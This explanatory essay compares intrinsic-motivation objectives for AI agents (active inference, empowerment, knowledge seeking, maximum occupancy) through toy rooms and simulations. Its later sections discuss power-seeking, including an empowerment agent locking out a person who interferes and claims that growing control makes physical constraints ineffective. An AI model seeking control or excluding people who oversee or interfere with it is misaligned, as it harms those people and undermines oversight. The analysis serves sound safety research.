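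Biehl and colleagues' general formula adds I(S:Θ|a) to the ambiguity term, which restores a kind of curiosity, but only about the rules (the model's parameters). *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) calls information about these parameters novelty and information about hidden states salience. If a coin toss resets the light before each visit, novelty is 0 because the agent knows the rules, but salience is 1 bit every time. An agent with flat preferences would therefore keep returning to check the light.

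The choice also arises in practical designs. *Multi-Modal and Multi-Factor Branching Time Active Inference* (Champion, Grześ and Bowman, 2022) divides the agent's observations into groups and includes a separate risk term for each group in the agent's score. A designer with no preference about one group must either drop its risk term or make the preferences over that group flat, and the agent may behave differently depending on which option the designer chooses.

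### Compatible in form

The formulas show that active inference is compatible with objectives other than expected free energy. Biehl and colleagues also think designers may be able to combine the motivations because they share a structure. For example, the sum of expected free energy and empowerment would make the fixed-light and switch rooms equally attractive at first, but after one visit only the switch room would stand out.

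The four motivations are all compatible with active inference, but they can lead to different behaviour. The four rooms have the same buttons and the same kinds of reading, but changing the formula changes which room the agent prefers and whether the preference lasts.

It also does not make the alternatives biologically plausible. Friston's group has argued that active inference is plausible with expected free energy as its objective, and replacing that objective could weaken the argument. Biehl and colleagues leave the question to later research and suggest that experiments on living organisms might test predictions on which the motivations differ.

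All four motivations require more computation the further the agent looks ahead, and variational inference does not reduce this. An agent that looks ten steps ahead, with two possible actions, two states and two readings at each step, needs a table of about a billion (2³⁰) predictions. Empowerment requires still more computation because, for every plan it evaluates, the agent must also search for the best distribution over later actions and predict beyond the end of the plan.

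### One principle behind them?

Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic Motivation as Constrained Entropy Maximization*, proposes that active inference and empowerment share more than an input, because both maximise entropy under constraints. Kiefer treats the maximum occupancy principle, in which agents value variety in their actions and in the states that follow, the same way. Kiefer does not discuss predictive information, but the idea extends to it easily, because predictive information is a mutual information, which is an entropy minus a conditional entropy.

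Written this way, each mutual information in this comparison is the variety in the sensor values minus the variety that some other variable leaves unexplained. That variable is the rules for knowledge seeking, the earlier readings for predictive information, the hidden state for expected free energy with flat preferences, and the agent's own later actions for empowerment. The noise room scores zero on all of these measures because none of these variables accounts for the variation in its readings.

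However, only the constraints distinguish the motivations, and the general principle does not specify which constraint an agent should have. The principle also does not cover expected free energy with the preferences deleted, because this leaves only ambiguity, −H(S|E), which contains no entropy to maximise. Kiefer avoids this problem by removing the utility term from the other side of the identity, leaving the information gain about hidden states. Kiefer therefore describes a different agent from Biehl and colleagues when discussing active inference without preferences.

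Kiefer also argues that active inference agents are in effect empowered, because they choose states that make their actions informative about their observations. The room examples do not support this. For a fixed plan, the fixed-light room offers 1 bit of information about the hidden state and no empowerment, while the switch room offers no information about the hidden state and 1 bit of empowerment.

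Kiefer's derivation also contains an error. Kiefer writes the information between an agent's policies and its observations as the entropy of the policies minus the entropy of the observations given the policies. This mixes two correct formulas that Kiefer gives earlier, each of which subtracts a variable's conditional entropy from the entropy of that same variable. In the quiet room, with both buttons equally likely, the mistaken version gives 1 − 0 = 1 bit of control over a reading that never changes. The correct value is 0, which agrees with the remark by Klyubin and colleagues that an agent with a hundred actions and only one perceived result has no control.

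A correct relation follows from the chain rule for mutual information. Suppose the agent has entered a room, knows how its sensor works and can affect the final reading only by changing the state. Then, for any distribution over its button presses A:

I(E:S) = I(A:S) + I(E:S|A)

The information that the reading carries about the state is the sum of control, which is what the agent determined by its own choice, and discovery, which is what it could not have known even after choosing. For a given total, an agent with more control therefore has less to discover. When both buttons are equally likely, the total is 1 bit in both rooms with a light, but it is all control in the switch room and all discovery in the fixed-light room.

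A maximum occupancy agent would instead value all four rooms equally if it were set up as in the published experiments. Kiefer notes that these by default gave weight only to variety in actions, not in states. Every room has two buttons and so offers the same choice of actions, even though the buttons work in only one room. Supporters of maximum occupancy argue that goals emerge because the agent avoids death, which they model as a state with no further choice of action and zero entropy. Kiefer replies that real death would break down the boundary between agent and environment and so increase the entropy of the whole system. An agent that maximised entropy without constraints should then find death attractive, so its apparent will to live must come from an implicit constraint that keeps agent and environment separate.

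## What follows for knowledge-seeking and power-seeking agents

Biehl and colleagues do not discuss power-seeking. Later authors connected two of the objectives compared in the paper, knowledge seeking and empowerment, to the worry in AI safety that capable agents will try to gain control. Whether the connection holds depends on what each objective rewards.

### Surprise and knowledge

Laurent Orseau, who works on the theory of universal agents, and his colleagues proposed three knowledge-seeking agents, which Aslanides and colleagues describe in a common notation. The agents differ only in their rewards. The Square agent's reward is minus the probability that its mixture gave to what it observed, and the Shannon agent's is minus the logarithm of that probability, so both seek improbable observations. The KL agent's reward is the drop in the entropy of its weights, which is the information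 gain that Biehl and colleagues adopt.

In a deterministic world, an observation can be improbable only because the agent does not yet know which environment it is in, so seeking surprise amounts to seeking knowledge. This no longer holds when observations are noisy. In the noise room of the four-room example, two coin-toss readings give the Shannon agent an average of 2 bits of reward on every visit. The fixed-light room gives it 1 bit once and nothing afterwards, so the agent prefers the noise room from the start and keeps preferring it. The KL agent would choose the light first.

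Aslanides and colleagues tested the agents in a 10 × 10 maze. One tile held a dispenser that gave a reward with probability 0.75 at each step. The agent could sense only its reward and which neighbouring tiles were walls. They ran each configuration 50 times, with agents that planned six steps ahead using 600 samples, and scored the knowledge seekers by how much of the maze they explored.

The results depended on the agent's model. With one model, the agent knew the layout and was unsure only where the dispenser was. Once it found the dispenser, it had nothing left to learn, and the random payouts were the only remaining source of surprise. The Square and Shannon agents stayed there, while the KL agent wandered at random and so explored slightly more. With the other model, the agent began uncertain about every tile. All three agents explored more, and the KL agent explored the most by a considerable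 margin. In one run it came across the dispenser early, ignored it, and had discovered over 90% of the maze by step 440. An approximation of AIXI, which seeks reward, had almost stopped exploring by about step 150 with either model.

The Shannon agent's results call for some caution. The planning algorithm requires a maximum reward as input, but this agent's reward has no upper limit, so the experimenters had to choose one arbitrarily.

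Knowledge seeking can also help an agent maximise reward. AIXI may stop exploring too early and never find the best behaviour. The BayesExp agent follows AIXI's policy by default, but switches to the KL agent's policy for a while whenever the information it expects to gain exceeds a threshold that shrinks over time. BayesExp is "weakly asymptotically optimal": with probability 1, the average gap between its value and the best achievable value shrinks to zero. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, point out that agents that satisfy such guarantees die with certainty. To be sure of missing nothing, an agent has to keep trying things, and in a world with fatal actions it eventually tries one.

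### Control as a means and as an end

A knowledge seeker may pursue control even though it does not value control for itself. Suppose the fixed-light room is locked and a button in the switch room opens it. A knowledge seeker that plans far enough ahead will go to the switch room and press the button. This is instrumental power-seeking, because the agent wants control only for what it can use that control to learn. Once it has seen the light, it no longer needs the button. An agent that maximises empowerment values the switch room whether or not any door is locked, because control is its final goal.

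Empowerment is a narrow measure of power. It counts distinguishable outcomes regardless of their value, so a switch offers 1 bit whether it controls a lamp or a hospital's electricity supply. Other agents appear in the formula only as part of the environment. Suppose a person in the room tosses a coin after each press and flips the light if the coin lands heads. The agent's empowerment falls from 1 bit to 0. Locking the person out restores it to 1 bit, and the formula has no penalty for doing so.

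### Does a universal agent maximise empowerment?

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue that universal agents seek power for its own sake as well as for reward. They start from Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues designed to replace AIXI's exhaustive search with learning. Self-AIXI keeps a second weighted mixture, over policies, and uses it to predict its own behaviour. It takes the action that would earn the most reward if it then behaved as predicted. Each choice is at least as good as the predicted one, and Self-AIXI uses the improved choices to update the mixture.

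Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected performance approaches AIXI's if the true environment is among those the agent considers and the agent's own policy is among the policies it considers. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes the second requirement as crucial. The proof also assumes a technical condition that Catt and colleagues conjecture but do not prove.

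Hayashi and Takahashi reinterpret a term that measures the gap between the optimal policy, π\*, and the agent's predictions of its own actions, ζ. The term is KL[π\*||ζ]. They present it as an established part of Self-AIXI, but the original definition does not contain it. They add it themselves with a weight λ, and setting λ to zero recovers the original agent. Their argument has four steps:

1. Calculating empowerment requires p(z|outcome), the probability that the agent took the action sequence z given what followed.
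2. This probability is usually too hard to calculate, so variational empowerment uses an approximation, q(z|outcome). The result is the mutual information minus KL[p(z|outcome)||q(z|outcome)].
3. Hayashi and Takahashi set p(z|outcome) equal to the optimal policy's probabilities for the actions, multiplied together, and q(z|outcome) equal to the product of the agent's self-predictions. The divergence then becomes the sum of KL[π\*||ζ] over the steps, which is the term they added.
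4. As Self-AIXI learns, ζ approaches π\* and the divergence shrinks to zero. They conclude that the agent maximises variational empowerment, and that AIXI does too.

The third step mistakenly equates two different probabilities. A policy gives the probability of an action before its outcome is known, while p(z|outcome) is the probability that the agent took action z, given the outcome. An agent in the switch room might press each button with probability 0.5, but once the light is on, the probability that it pressed the "on" button is 1. If the two probabilities were always equal, outcomes would carry no information about actions, and one-step empowerment would be zero everywhere.

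The fourth step makes an estimate of empowerment match its true value but does not increase that value. An agent in the quiet room can learn to predict its own actions perfectly and still have no control over what it senses.

The added term may not change what the agent does. Hayashi and Takahashi say in an appendix that it can drop out of the choice of action when the optimal policy is deterministic, as AIXI's is except when actions tie. Their formula also subtracts the term with a positive λ. This penalises actions that the optimal policy favours more than the agent predicts, which is the opposite of the term's stated purpose.

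The derivation therefore renames a term and does not show that a universal agent acquires resources or influence in the world. Hayashi and Takahashi also argue informally, using an agent that must choose between two regions with the same short-term reward, one with many possible actions and one with few. They say a reward seeker might be indifferent, but an empowerment seeker prefers the one with more actions because it has more potential for finding valuable strategies later. However, this reason is instrumental, and a reward seeker that looked far enough ahead would share it.

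They extend their concern to an AI scientist that pursues truth purely out of curiosity. Such a scientist might well want more equipment and computing power, for the same reason the knowledge seeker wanted the button to the locked room. Control would help it satisfy its curiosity but would not be its goal.

### How far Thorstad's criticism reaches

Most formal work on power-seeking concerns the instrumental kind. Several theorems aim to show that agents with many different goals would seek power, but the philosopher David Thorstad disputes how much they prove about the risk to humanity. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he distinguishes the claim that power would help an agent achieve its goals from the claim that the agent would pursue power. Money, for example, would help Thorstad with many goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because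 he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The argument for catastrophe depends on a still stronger claim, that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

Thorstad raises five objections to the theorems:

- Many establish something weaker than the argument needs, for example that agents keep their options open or avoid being shut down.
- They treat agents as clever enough to defeat humanity, yet represent them with simple models from reinforcement learning.
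- They assume almost nothing about the choices that designers will make.
- Some of the threats they describe have simple technical fixes.
- They consider agents that lack moral understanding or motivation.

An agent that values empowerment for its own sake avoids part of this criticism. Control is its objective, so nobody has to prove that it will pursue it. If it has no other objective, it also lacks moral motivation by design, and nobody has to defend that as an assumption. The objection about designers applies differently, since someone would have to choose to build such an agent.

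Empowerment cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of action sequences that the agent considers. An agent that considers only a single press of one of two buttons can have at most 1 bit. The switch room already provides that, so controlling a whole city with the same two buttons would not increase its empowerment. The agent would still have a reason to lock out the person with the coin. Valuing empowerment directly can therefore set an agent against people who interfere with it, but does not by itself imply unlimited expansion.

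### Does exploring increase control?

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), who include Polani and Friston, link the two motivations more closely. They argue in *Active Inference* that exploration raises empowerment, so an active inference agent gains control without having it as an explicit objective. They calculate this in a small T-maze with cheese in one arm and a shock in the other. The agent can go left, go right or visit the cue. Once it enters an arm it cannot leave, and it keeps observing the same thing whatever it does.

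At the start, going left and going right have the same predicted result, an even chance of cheese or shock. The agent therefore has only two distinguishable options, an arm or the cue, and its empowerment is 1 bit. Once the agent is in an arm, its empowerment is 0. After the agent reads the cue, each of the three actions leads to a different known observation, and empowerment rises to log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits.

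These figures measure the control the agent could have, given its beliefs, if it were free to choose any action. Wilson and colleagues distinguish this from "actual" empowerment, which takes the agent's preferences into account. In an example they borrow from Polani, a footballer with the ball has many options, but one who wants to score and is in front of an open goal has only one. An agent that loves cheese has zero actual empowerment because it always visits the cue and then takes the cheese.

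The rise to 1.585 bits also depends on how the designer describes the observations. The version of the maze in pymdp, a software library for active inference, records the agent's position, its reward and the cue separately, which gives 24 possible observations. Since each action leads to a different position, empowerment is already at its maximum at the start, and reading the cue cannot increase it. Wilson and colleagues suggest counting only the kinds of observation the agent has preferences about, here the reward. This would restore the rise, but it would make empowerment depend on preferences, whereas its inventors wanted a measure that needed no design for each task.

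Wilson and colleagues intend their hypothesis as a general one, and the fixed-light room is a counterexample. An agent that looks at the light gains 1 bit of information, but its empowerment stays at 0 because the buttons do nothing. Exploration increases empowerment only when the agent learns about the effects of its own actions, as it does from the cue. The room is also a counterexample to their converse claim that an agent needs empowerment to gain information, because the first reading arrives whatever the agent does.

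They also conclude that physical constraints lose their effect as an agent's empowerment grows, so AI governance has to rely on influencing the agent's preferences instead. The T-maze does not test this conclusion, because nobody in it tries to control the agent.

The traps in the maze also illustrate a problem with making human empowerment the goal of AI, as the online essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* proposes. People with very different final goals all benefit from having more options, so an AI could help them without knowing those goals. The main objection is that people often want options in order to use them up. A helper that maximised a person's empowerment in the T-maze would lead her to the cue and then keep her away from the cheese, because she would have no control once she entered the arm. Another difficulty, which the essay acknowledges, is that people could not tell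 selfish AI systems from altruistic ones by what they said and did, since both would seek empowerment as a means to their goals.

### Three motivations in simulation

Several simulations compare empowerment and active inference with the maximum occupancy principle. Rubén Moreno-Bote and Jorge Ramírez-Ruiz, who helped develop that principle, presented one comparison, *Empowerment, Free Energy Principle and Maximum Occupancy Principle Compared*, at a 2023 workshop. It used a grid world and a cart with a pole to balance, and the agents could observe everything. Empowerment agents favoured unstable balance points. Like the active inference agents, they kept to a small set of states and actions, whereas maximum occupancy agents roamed the grid and swung the pole about.

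In the poster *Empowerment, Free Energy Principle and Maximum Occupancy Principle (MOP) Compared*, Moreno-Bote, Ferro and Ramírez-Ruiz report that empowerment in the grid is highest at the centre of a room, and that even a tiny preference for food makes the active inference agent's behaviour deterministic. Because the agents could see the full state, they had no hidden states to investigate, so the comparison left out the curiosity that distinguishes active inference from ordinary reward seeking.

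Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, added hidden states. Their agents live on a 5 × 5 grid with food sources in two opposite corners. An agent can store up to 30 units of energy, uses one per step, gains 15 from food and dies at zero. At each step, each source has a 20% chance of switching between full and empty, and an agent can tell whether a source is full only by standing on it. The active inference agent prefers all combinations of position and energy equally, except those with no energy.

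The active inference agent's behaviour depended heavily on the sharpness of the softmax rule, which Mylonas and Moreno-Bote call d. At d = 0.5 the agent explored most of the grid but survived for only 539 steps on average. At d = 10 it survived for 4,883 steps and spent 99.8% of its time at one food source. The table compares the maximum occupancy agent with the active inference agent at d = 0.8, where the two survived for similar times and had similarly variable policies.

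| | Maximum occupancy | Active inference, d = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Trips between food sources per 1,000 steps | 13.3 | 3.8 |
| Time spent on a food source | 26% | 41% |
| Time spent two or more steps from food | 42% | 22% |

The active inference agent traveled between the sources less often than the maximum occupancy agent at every value of d. This is partly because, in this environment, the food and the only reliable observations are in the same two cells. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote expect an active inference agent to explore more widely in a world with more to find out.

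The penalty for death also matters. When it was zero, active inference agents with low or moderate d rated near-starvation above a full store of energy. A penalty of about 1,382, the value consistent with the agent's stated preferences, produced long-lived agents with almost no variety in their behaviour. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote used 100, which gave a mixture of survival and exploration but implies a much weaker aversion to death than the rest of the model implies. They say the maximum occupancy agent has no parameter to tune, although they chose to reward variety in its actions but not in its states.

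The empowerment agent went to one food source and explored only the area around it. It looked five steps ahead, while the sources are eight moves apart and the other two agents had an effective horizon of about 100 steps. Looking ten steps ahead would have required nearly 10 million action sequences for each state instead of 3,125, which the experimenters considered too much computation. The agent may therefore have stayed in one corner more because of its short horizon than because it was designed to maximize control.
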